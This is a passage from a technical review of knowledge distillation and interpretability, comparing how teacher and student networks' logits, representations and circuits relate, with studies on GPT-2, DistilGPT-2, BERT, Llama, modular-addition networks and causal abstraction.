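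Other results suggest that the representations of larger models are less likely to diverge. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic task, with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and 20 random starts per width, and found that wider networks learned more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues also found that representations moved closer to linear equivalence as they increased model capacity and dataset size. Training may therefore produce a similarity that a small KL divergence alone cannot guarantee. In that case, the similarity is evidence about how networks learn and does not follow from the closeness of their outputs.

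### Measuring the distance in logits

The KL divergence can be tiny even when the teacher's and student's logits differ greatly. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion. This token adds 0.000001 × ln(1,000), or about 0.0000069, to the KL divergence. The student assigns the missing probability to other tokens, which lowers the total by about 0.000001, to about 0.000006. Yet the student's logit for the token, relative to the other tokens' logits, is lower than the teacher's by ln(1,000), or about 6.9.

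Training on the KL divergence hardly corrects this error, because the slope of the loss with respect to this logit is only about −0.000001. A loss based on the squared difference between the logits would have a slope of about −13.8 and would push the student strongly towards the teacher's value.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore studied a distance that gives every logit equal weight. Adding a constant to all of a model's logits does not change its probabilities, so they first subtract the mean. If u and u′ are the two models' centred logits, the logit distance is the square root of

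d² = average over inputs x of Σ_y (u_y(x) − u′_y(x))²

The invented examples show how differently the two measures rank the same errors.

| Pair of models | KL divergence | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Three cities | 0.154 | 1.63 |
| One rare token, 10⁻⁶ against 10⁻⁹ | 0.000006 | 6.9 |
| Compass, ρ = 3 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| Compass, ρ = 18 | 0.0000003 | 25.5 |

The student in the cities example badly misjudges a likely answer, and has the largest KL divergence but the smallest logit distance. In the compass example, as the arrows get longer, the KL divergence approaches zero while the logit distance grows.

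A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, because d² is at least twice the KL divergence. The reverse requires an extra assumption. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, where τ is below one third, then

d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL

When τ is one in a million, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 760 million, so the bound guarantees a logit distance of at most 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 1.3 billionths. For a language model, the factor is large even when the distribution is more even. With 50,000 tokens, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1 in 50,000, so the factor is at least about 23 million.

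A better proof would not tighten the bound much. If one model gives the rarer of two outcomes a probability of 2τ and another gives it τ, the logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.69 however small τ is, but the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to τ. Any valid bound must therefore contain a factor of roughly 1/τ. Nielsen and colleagues show that the same holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

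With the logit distance, a guarantee about representations becomes possible again:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m μ)

Here m is the length of the embedding, and μ measures how much the teacher's logits vary along the direction, of the m the model uses, in which they vary least. If m is 50 and μ is 0.1, a logit distance of 1 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8, but a distance of 3 guarantees nothing. The guarantee is weak for any teacher that barely uses one of its dimensions, because a student can leave out that dimension without changing the logits much.

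### Students trained on logits

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether the choice of loss affects what students learn. They trained five teachers for each task. For each teacher, they trained five students with each of three losses: the KL divergence, the squared logit distance, and the sum of the absolute logit differences.

The synthetic task had two-dimensional inputs and seven labels. The second was CIFAR-100, the photograph collection that Stanton and colleagues used. The third, SUB, consists of generated images of birds in 33 classes, each with an annotated attribute such as the colour of the crest. The researchers trained the SUB teachers to encode both the class and the attribute in their embeddings, and the students learned from the teachers' outputs over the classes.

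Besides the mean canonical correlation, Nielsen and colleagues used their own measure of dissimilarity, which is the error that remains after converting the student's embeddings into the teacher's with the matrix from the identifiability theorem. Its scale depends on the size of the embeddings, so its values can be meaningfully compared only within a task.

| Task | Model | Correct labels | Mean canonical correlation | Dissimilarity | Correct attributes |
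|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Teacher | 99.9% | | | |
| | KL student | 99.9% | 0.58 | 49.5 | |
| | Absolute-logit student | 99.9% | 0.999 | 1.44 | |
| | Squared-logit student | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.20 | |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher | 54.0% | | | |
| | KL student | 48.0% | 0.515 | 87.6 | |
| | Absolute-logit student | 49.2% | 0.767 | 4.56 | |
| | Squared-logit student | 49.3% | 0.763 | 0.66 | |
| SUB | Teacher | 91% | | | 92% |
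| | KL student | 93% | 0.42 | 3,100 | 6% |
| | Absolute-logit student | 92% | 0.99 | 10.0 | 75% |
| | Squared-logit student | 92% | 0.99 | 1.6 | 72% |

On SUB, the KL students identified the birds slightly better than their teachers did, but a linear probe recovered the attribute from their embeddings only 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. The same kind of probe succeeded 92% of the time on the teachers' embeddings. Testing only the students' labels would not have revealed this difference.

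The comparison doesn't fully isolate the choice of measure. On the synthetic task and on SUB, the students trained on logits also reached a lower KL divergence from their teachers than the KL students did. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the KL loss was harder to minimise, and not only because it permits different representations. Still, KL training as done in these experiments left large differences in the embeddings of students whose labels were as accurate as their teachers'.

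The CIFAR-100 students were less accurate than their teachers, and even those trained on logits reached a correlation of only about 0.77. The teacher and student networks differed in size for this task, but had the same architecture for the other tasks.

None of these experiments involved a language model, and Nielsen and colleagues leave that test to future work. They also warn that if the teacher's logits for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, a student trained on them will learn the noise. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point in a text, so this could be a greater problem in language modeling than in a task with 33 kinds of bird.

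Training on logits is also impossible for an outsider who receives only the teacher's text. A token with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million samples from the same point in the same prompt. Ordinary quantities of training text will therefore almost never contain evidence of whether the teacher's probability was one in a million or one in a billion. Hard labels thus lack most of the output information that the last-layer guarantee depends on.

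### Recovering a whole network from its function

For some simpler networks, the outputs determine far more than the last layer. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A network's outputs can reveal some of its internal structure. For example, a network with one neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 6) outputs 0 until x reaches 3, after which the output rises with a slope of 2. Someone who can choose x and observe the output can find the kink at 3, which is where the neuron switches on. But they can't tell how the factor of 2 is split between the neuron's input and output weights, because 2 × ReLU(x − 3) is the same function.

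Every ReLU network has this scaling ambiguity. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also reorder the neurons within a layer. Neither operation changes what the network computes or, in any interesting sense, how it does so.

Rolnick and Körding's *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proved that a ReLU network's layers, weights and biases can often be recovered from its outputs, except for the order and scaling of neurons within a layer. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on along a straight line, and the line's equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to scaling and sign. A neuron in a later layer switches on along a line that bends wherever it crosses the line of a neuron in an earlier layer. The bends show the order of the layers, and the size of each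 bend gives the weight between the two neurons. With more inputs, the lines become flat surfaces.

The method only needs to query the network. It tests points along random lines through the input space to find where the slope of the network's output changes. It then fits a flat surface at each of these places and checks whether the surface continues far away without bending. If the surface doesn't bend, it belongs to the first layer. To find the next layer, the method follows the remaining surfaces to where they cross the ones it has already identified.

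Rolnick and Körding tried this on small networks, some untrained and some trained on handwritten digits or a memorisation task. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. The errors in the recovered weights were very small, but they did not identify a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

The theorem has several conditions:

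- The network is fully connected, and its function changes slope at every boundary where a neuron switches on or off.
- For any two connected neurons, the boundaries cross somewhere.
- The network doesn't belong to a set of exceptions so small that random weights would almost never produce one.

The second condition fails for a substantial share of possible networks. If one neuron is off whenever a neuron it feeds into is on, a small change in the weight between them doesn't affect the output, so no number of queries could determine that weight.

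Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, asked which changes to a network's weights leave its function intact. For architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before it, they proved that only reordering and scaling do so in general. For each of these architectures, they also constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to those two operations. This shows that some networks' weights can be recovered to that extent, but not that all can. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the freedom to change the weights without changing the function varies from one setting of the weights to another, even within a single architecture.

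Where the conditions hold, a student that matched its teacher exactly on all inputs would have the same neurons and connections, apart from their order and scale. It would also have the same size, since the function determines the architecture. A smaller student must therefore produce a different output from its teacher on some input, even if no test set includes such an input.

Real comparisons between a teacher and its student are far from meeting these conditions. The outputs have to match on every possible input, including combinations of numbers that resemble no image or text, but distillation and testing use a limited set of natural inputs. The recovery method needs precise outputs, and Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to them would stop it from working. Large language models also don't have the required form, because their attention layers multiply and normalise activations,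 which produces functions without flat pieces and sharp bends.

### One function, several hidden layers

Without such conditions, even very simple networks can compute the same function from different representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found this by analysing two-layer networks with no ReLU or other nonlinear step, where the mathematics is tractable. They also found that networks with similar representations can compute different functions.

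Two networks can produce identical outputs from different hidden representations. Suppose each network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to output a. One has the hidden representation (a, 0), the other has (a, 5b), and both use an output layer that reads only the first entry. Their outputs are identical for every input, but a researcher who compared the hidden layers would find that the second network's activity depends mainly on b, which has no effect on its output. Two networks could also have the same hidden representation, (a, b), while one outputs a and the other outputs b.

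The diversity condition excludes this kind of case at the last layer of a language model, because it requires the outputs to depend on every dimension of the final vector. No such condition applies to the earlier layers, which can carry information that later layers ignore. A direct comparison of activations can therefore show large differences between two models with the same outputs. Those differences alone don't show that the models produce their answers in different ways.

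Braun and colleagues also found that much of this freedom disappears when a network's outputs have to withstand random errors in its weights. Such networks must use representations specific to the task. The example suggests that this is because irrelevant information stays out of the output only while the weights are exact. If the output layer's weight on the second entry changes from 0 to 0.1, the network with (a, 0) still outputs a, but the other outputs a + 0.5b.

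Braun and colleagues conclude that aligned representations may reflect computational advantages, such as noise tolerance, and not just a shared function. Two models that both had to tolerate noise could therefore develop similar representations even if neither had learned from the other.

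## What comparisons of circuits in teachers and students have found

The theorems don't establish how a real student arrives at answers like its teacher's, so some researchers have looked inside particular pairs of models. The pair they have studied most closely is GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, and DistilGPT-2, which the AI company Hugging Face trained with GPT-2 as the teacher. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters in 12 layers, and DistilGPT-2 has 82 million in six.

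Each layer of both models has 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head copies information between tokens, and its attention weights set how much each token receives from the tokens before it. The MLP then transforms the information at each token separately. All components add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. After a final rescaling, this total is the vector f(x) that determines the logits. Researchers number layers and heads from zero and write L9H1 for head 1 in layer 9.

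### Finding a circuit

Haskins and Adams looked for the circuit that each model uses to continue a number sequence. Their prompts consist of sentences like "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." and stop just before the next number. They measure performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct number minus the logit of the last number given. Both models can do the task, but the student does it by a smaller margin. GPT-2, the teacher, averages 6.11, which makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the last number given. DistilGPT-2, the student, averages 3.75, which makes it about 43 times as likely.

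Haskins and Adams removed components one at a time, a procedure known as ablation. They replaced each component's activation with its average over corrupted prompts that lack the sequence, and kept the component in the circuit if this reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. They then tested the whole circuit by ablating everything outside it, which reduced the logit difference by 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. Ablating the circuit instead reduced the logit difference to about −0.3 in both models, so neither could do the task any more.

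Ablation shows that a model needs a component, and activation patching gives a better idea of what that component contributes. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, inserts one activation from a run on the clean prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference returns. Haskins and Adams did this at the final token, where the model produces its answer. Patching the teacher's L7H11 restored 0.164, about eight times as much as the next-best head in its layer. In the student, L3H11 restored 0.344, about six times as much as the next best. Both heads also attend from the final token to the numbers, so they appear to do the same job of bringing the numbers to the final token.

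### Heads that the student kept and lost

Of four important roles in the teacher's circuit, Haskins and Adams found three in the student.

| Role | Teacher head | Student head | Loss when ablated, teacher | Loss when ablated, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links each number to earlier ones | L4H4 | L2H4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves the numbers to the final token | L7H11 | L3H11 | 42% | 73% |
| Produces the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | 35% | 78% |
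| Detects repeated elements | L1H5 | None found | 28% | |

The student also seems to have merged two of the teacher's MLPs. The correct answer emerges in layers 9 and 10 of the teacher but in layer 4 of the student, and the student's layer 4 MLP has activations similar to those of both teacher MLPs (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69). The teacher's layer 8 MLP pushes the output towards the number already given, so removing it slightly improves the teacher's performance. Haskins and Adams found no close counterpart to this MLP in the student.

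The student depends far more than the teacher on each head it kept. Ablating one component causes an average loss of 12.2% in the student and 3.1% in the teacher, a fourfold difference. The student has half as many components, so each has to do about twice as much on average, but that explains only part of the difference. Haskins and Adams attribute the difference to the student's lack of backup heads, which can take over part of a role when the main head is missing.

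Heads with the same role in the teacher and the student can still work somewhat differently. To see what the heads that produce the next number write into the residual stream, Haskins and Adams converted the heads' output into logits. The correct next number was among the top five tokens in 87% of cases for the teacher's head and 97% for the student's. The last number given, which is the wrong answer, was among the top five in 59% of cases for the teacher's head but only 4% for the student's. The student's head therefore promotes almost only the new number, while the teacher's also promotes the old one, so other components presumably have to select between them.

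### The same tests on BERT and Llama

Haskins and Adams repeated parts of this work on two other pairs. One was BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and its six-layer student, DistilBERT. Again, the student lacked the teacher's head for repeated elements. Ablating the head that links the numbers reduced the logit difference by 7% in BERT and by 100% in DistilBERT.

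The last MLPs of the two models have very similar activations (0.93), but ablating them lowers performance by 77% in BERT and only 5% in DistilBERT. Haskins and Adams take this as a sign that the two models use different algorithms. But both models barely do the task and they behave differently on it, which makes the case less striking. On 384 prompts, the average logit difference was 0.71 for BERT and −0.17 for DistilBERT, so the student on average gave the wrong number a higher score than the right one.

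Llama-3.1-8B and its pruned student, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, behave much more alike on this task, with logit differences of 4.18 for the teacher and 4.87 for the student. Haskins and Adams did not map full circuits in models of this size, but they ablated every component. Only two ablations reduced the teacher's performance by 20% or more, those of the MLPs in its first two layers, and either one made it fail completely. The student also failed without its first two MLPs, but ablating any of six other components, all in its last three layers, reduced its performance by at least 20%.

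The pattern was similar on short factual questions. The teacher's logit difference was 3.24 and the student's was 2.53. Ablating a single component lowered the logit difference by more than 10% for 1.9% of the student's components, compared with 0.7% of the teacher's. So the Minitron student gives similar answers with less redundancy. It is unknown whether it uses the same algorithm as the teacher, because nobody identified what the individual components do.

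### A single score for internal similarity

Mapping circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams propose a score that a program can compute. It gives each component an influence I between 0 and 1, which is the loss from ablating it divided by the largest such loss in the same model. It then pairs each teacher component c with the student component c′ of the same type that has the most similar activations, and calls that similarity S. The alignment score is

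A = average over teacher components of S(c, c′) × (1 − |I(c) − I(c′)|)

Haskins and Adams checked the score by adding random noise to the student's activations. The score fell as the noise grew and levelled off at about 0.2, so it is sensitive to severe damage. Its results for undamaged students are harder to interpret. The logit differences below come from the averages and gaps they report for each pair.

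| Models | Task | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Minitron | Factual questions | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama, Minitron | Number sequence | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | Number sequence | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | Sequence of number words | 3.9 | −1.7 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | Indirect object | 3.2 | −0.5 | 0.92 |
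| BERT, DistilBERT | Number sequence | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2, DistilBERT (not teacher and student) | Number sequence | 6.1 | −0.2 | 0.77 |

DistilGPT-2 scores almost the same on number words ("four, five, six") as on digits, although it can no longer do the task with words. A model can therefore score 0.94 with a circuit that doesn't work. This is probably because the formula gives full weight to pairs of heads that have no effect on the task in either model. Such a pair with a similarity of 0.95 adds 0.95 to the sum, while an important pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.6 adds only 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. Most components matter little for any one task, so the score mainly reflects how similar the two models are in the parts that don't affect the task.

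The exact scores also depend on how influence is scaled and how components are paired. In a check with 100 prompts, the GPT-2 pair's score ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 as these choices varied, but the order of the three teacher–student pairs stayed the same.

### Comparing whole layers

Researchers also compare all of a layer's activations at once, most often with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, used it on GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Let each row of X hold one model's activations for one text, and let each row of Y hold the other model's activations for the same text. Then

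CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(XXᵀ, YYᵀ) / √(HSIC(XXᵀ, XXᵀ) × HSIC(YYᵀ, YYᵀ))

XXᵀ is a table of how similar the first model's activations are for each pair of texts, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second model. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly two such tables vary together after centring. Like a correlation coefficient, the formula gives 1 if the two models have the same pattern of similarities between texts, and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

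Two networks can compute the same function and still have a low CKA. In the earlier example, two networks both output a, one from the hidden representation (a, 0) and the other from (a, 5b). If a and b are independent and vary equally, the CKA between these layers is only 0.04, because the unused 5b accounts for most of the variation in the second layer. CKA can also be high when the functions differ. Two networks that both represent (a, b) have a CKA of 1, even if one outputs a and the other b.

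Rotation and uniform rescaling also leave CKA unchanged, but other linear changes can alter it. The same linear functions can be computed from the representations (a, b) and (a, 5b), yet their CKA is 0.73. Two models can therefore satisfy the identifiability theorem exactly and still score well below 1.

When the teacher and student have different depths, the result depends on which layers the researcher pairs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared a 12-layer teacher with its six-layer student on 1,000 simple stories, averaging each story's activations over its tokens. When they paired layers with the same number, the student's last layer had a CKA of 0.31 with the teacher's layer 5. When they spread the student's layers over the teacher's full depth, the student's last layer was paired with the teacher's layer 11, and the CKA was 0.79. They conclude that the student passes through the teacher's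 stages in fewer steps, which is plausible. But averaging over tokens removes the information about what a model stores at each position in the text, and circuits depend on that information.

### One task lost, another kept

Faumi and Sumanathilaka then studied two tasks for which earlier researchers had mapped GPT-2's circuits in detail. One is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2, attention heads in late layers, called name movers, copy the correct name to the final token.

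GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time, while DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so DistilGPT-2's errors are systematic. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may tend to choose whichever name occurs more often, but they didn't test this.

The comparison of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 used direct logit attribution to see which components produce the answer. Since f(x) is a sum of contributions, the dot product of each contribution with a token's vector is the amount it adds to that token's logit. This method leaves out indirect effects, so it attributes little or nothing to a head that only supplies information to a later head. GPT-2's strongest layer added 2.74 to the logit difference between the two names, compared with 0.017 for DistilGPT-2's strongest layer.

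The other task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 makes sense. GPT-2 put 85.5% of its probability on such endings, and DistilGPT-2 put 75.0%. Direct logit attribution showed the largest contributions to the output around layer 9 in the teacher and layer 4 in the student. The teacher's head L9H1 and the student's head L4H1 were among the main contributors. These heads also produce the next number in Haskins and Adams' circuit. The two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945.

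Only the second task helps much in judging whether similar behaviour implies a similar process. On the first, the student's answers mostly differ from the teacher's, so there is no shared behaviour to explain. That failure shows only that a student can lose an ability in distillation, as do DistilGPT-2's failure on number words and most of the BERT results. The cases in which both models succeed are the greater-than task, the number sequence in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, and the two tasks for Llama and Minitron. In the two cases where researchers identified the roles of components, the main steps look much the same in student and teacher, though the student has fewer backup components.

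The evidence for the greater-than task is incomplete. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report no patching of L4H1 and say that a full account would have to trace the causal chain from the first year to the answer. A correlation between attention patterns can't replace that causal tracing. On the names task, one student head's attention pattern had a correlation of 0.78 with that of a teacher's name mover, yet the student's head did not select the right name. Haskins and Adams ablated L4H1 and showed that the student depends on it, but on a different task.

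### The student's starting weights

A more serious problem is that DistilGPT-2 didn't start from random weights. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say it began with every other layer of GPT-2, and use this to explain why the first layers of the two models are nearly identical. But they describe the match between L9H1 and L4H1 as active remapping by the student. If the student's layer 4 began as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, the student may have had this head before distillation training began.

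Hugging Face's *[distillation] big update w/ new weights* (2019) includes the script that copied the attention and MLP weights of teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 into layers 0 to 5 of DistilBERT. The script also copies the teacher's token embeddings. It handles BERT and the related model RoBERTa but not GPT-2. Hugging Face writes in its guide to the code that it applied the same method to GPT-2, so it probably copied the same layers for DistilGPT-2.

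The positions of the matched heads support the idea that the student started from the teacher's weights. On the number task, the teacher's L4H4, L7H11 and L9H1 correspond to the student's L2H4, L3H11 and L4H1. The script would have put them in those layers, and the head numbers are also the same. The order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of neurons, so a student that learned these roles from fresh weights would match the teacher's head numbers only by chance. With 12 possible numbers per head, the chance of all three matching is about 1 in 1,700, even if the layers are given. The head that the student lost, L1H5, was in a layer that the script leaves out.

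Faumi and Sumanathilaka's measurements on ordinary stories fit this too. The attention patterns of corresponding heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 when they spread the student's layers over the teacher's, and 0.63 when they paired layers with the same number. (They list teacher layers 7 and 9 as the partners of student layers 3 and 4, as in the copying script, although the formula they give for the pairing produces 6 and 8.)

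Other results fit the script less well. In the greater-than circuit, L1H5 helps GPT-2 to encode the first year. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched the student's L1H5 and found an effect nearly as large as the teacher's, 0.47 against 0.56 on their scale. According to the script, that student head would have started as a copy of the teacher's L2H5. Either training gave it a new role or L2H5 could already do something similar, and neither study tested which. The matched attention heads in BERT and DistilBERT don't follow the script either, although the copying is documented for those models. Haskins and Adams matched the teacher's L4H2 with the student's L1H9, but the script fills student layer 1 from teacher layer 2. Roles in those models were less distinct, so the matches may be less reliable.

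Copied weights alone also don't guarantee that a circuit survives. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the student's failure on the names task to its lack of depth, since GPT-2's name movers are in layers 9 to 11 and the student doesn't have that many layers. But if Hugging Face copied the same layers as for DistilBERT, the student began with three of the five main name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L11H2, in its own layers 4 and 5. Haskins and Adams found a weak name mover in the student at L5H2, which is where L11H2 would have ended up. The number of layers therefore doesn't settle why the student failed. It may have lacked the heads that name movers depend on, or training may have changed them.

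All three students in these studies share weight ancestry with their teachers, including Minitron, which began with half of Llama's layers. DistilBERT's 2019 update also added an optional loss term that pulls the student's last-layer activations towards the teacher's. With that update, Hugging Face released new DistilBERT weights trained on a modified loss. If the developers used the optional term, some of the internal similarity was a direct aim of training rather than a result of matching outputs.

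Developers copy layers from the teacher into the student before training because it helps the student perform better. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of which layers to copy significantly affected performance when they distilled BERT for particular tasks. The starting weights can therefore still affect the student after training, so if one of its attention heads matches one of the teacher's, it is harder to attribute the match to training on the teacher's outputs.

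Neither study included a control model trained independently of the teacher. The closest is Haskins and Adams' comparison of GPT-2 with DistilBERT, which gave the alignment score of 0.77. Those two models have different architectures and were trained on different tasks, and DistilBERT can't continue the number sequence. Any of these differences could explain the lower score. A six-layer model with GPT-2's design, trained from random weights without a teacher, would be a useful control. Without one, it's unclear whether L4H1 resembles L9H1 because Hugging Face copied it, because training on GPT-2's outputs led the student to use such a head, or because models of this kind usually develop one.

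### Distilled reasoning models

The students in these studies are small models trained to predict ordinary text. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) instead examined three students that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They compared each student with its Qwen base model but did not look inside R1, so they compared the students before and after distillation, not student with teacher.

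They used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two models with a shared list of features. For each token, it reads both models' activations and switches on a few features. Each feature has one vector for the base model and another for the distilled model, and the crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations by adding up the vectors of the active features. The relative size of a feature's two vectors,

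size in the distilled model / (size in the base model + size in the distilled model)

is 0.5 if both models use it equally, near 1 if only the distilled model uses it and near 0 if only the base model does.

Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the middle layers of the models, using 400 million tokens, half from a collection with reasoning by R1 and half from general text. Most features had a value near 0.5, as expected for models that share weights. The features most specific to the distilled models included some that became active when the model expressed doubt about its reasoning, often at the word "wait", or checked a calculation.

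To test whether these features affect the output, they chose words that mark a type of reasoning, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". They then removed features that were often active on these words and had a value above 0.5. The words' logits fell clearly in the distilled models but hardly changed in the base models. The selection somewhat favours this result, because these features have larger vectors in the distilled model, so removing them takes more away there.

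Baek and Tegmark ran a second test that doesn't have this problem. They added a single feature's vector to the distilled model's activations while it was working. Adding one feature made the model check its answer repeatedly, even for "What is 5-1?". Adding another shortened its reasoning about the sequence 16, 32, 48. Without that addition, it considered several unnecessary alternatives before settling on 64. They could not get the base model to correct itself more often using its own related features.

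Training on R1's reasoning therefore seems to have given the students internal features that influence how they reason. It is unknown whether R1 has the same features, or whether training on another teacher's reasoning, or on human reasoning that often uses "wait", would have produced them too. Haskins and Adams cite this work as showing that a student can reproduce its teacher's predictions with different mechanisms. But the work can't show that, because it didn't measure the teacher's mechanisms or how closely the students' predictions matched R1's.

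## Telling an inherited computation from one learned twice

The matched heads in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 could come from copied weights, from training on the teacher's outputs, or from the task itself. Such a match is stronger evidence of inheritance when fewer independent models use the same mechanism. Suppose a student that inherits a mechanism, through weights or outputs, always shows it. If 95% of independent models would show it too, finding it multiplies the odds of inheritance by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If only 10% would, finding it multiplies the odds by 10.

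### Do independent networks learn the same thing?

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) describes the universality hypothesis as the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that large models come to represent the world in similar ways even when they learn from different kinds of data. Even if that is right, it concerns representations, and Braun and colleagues showed that networks with the same representation can compute different functions.

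Researchers have tested universality most closely on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 59. They described two algorithms that both place the numbers around a circle. Twelve numbers are enough to show how the algorithms differ.

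The Clock algorithm adds angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, which attention makes possible.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. Every other pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, which runs from 30° to 210°, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

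Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor lowers a Pizza network's confidence in its answer as a and b get further apart on the circle. Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, so they give the same answers, but their logits differ. For each of three circles in one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%.

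Zhong and colleagues could push networks towards either algorithm by adjusting the mix of ordinary attention and a fixed pattern that treats both numbers alike. Networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. At some settings, a wide teacher would therefore tend to learn the Pizza and a narrower student the Clock, even with the same training data. The two algorithms cover only part of what the networks learned. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study.

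Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza aren't different algorithms in practice, because the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They grouped all the neurons that use the same circle and examined the inputs to those neurons just after the attention step. A Clock network should produce a circle there, and a Pizza network should produce a filled disc, because the midpoint between two points on a circle falls inside it. They tested one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the same disc in both. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The results were almost indistinguishable between networks with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention.

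One of their designs, which received the two numbers side by side without adding or mixing them first, instead formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universality, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. Nearly all of these networks share an algorithm by that standard, but not by a stricter one. The claim that a student "uses its teacher's algorithm" also depends on the standard chosen, and under a loose one, many independent models would qualify too.

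The same research group had already argued for a single shared method in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). That paper also describes a dispute over networks that learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). One team proposed that these networks and the modular-addition networks use one general algorithm, which represents the items being combined as matrices. A second team reverse-engineered permutation networks trained under identical conditions and instead found circuits based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a set of permutations can be divided.

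### What a causal test adds

A pattern in a network's activations doesn't show what the network does with it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network and guesses where the network stores each of the algorithm's intermediate values. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, by replacing the activation at the chosen place with one from a second input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

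Their example is a network that adds three digits, x + y + z. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3) the normal output is 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the activation at L with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6) should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

The hypothesis and two rival hypotheses all predict an output of 12, so getting 12 would not distinguish between them. A different second input would produce a result that does.

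| What L holds | Output with L from (4, 5, 6) | Output with L from (4, 7, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| Something later layers ignore | 6 | 6 |

This is why Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs. If the prediction holds for all of them, and so does the one for the location that stores z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects.

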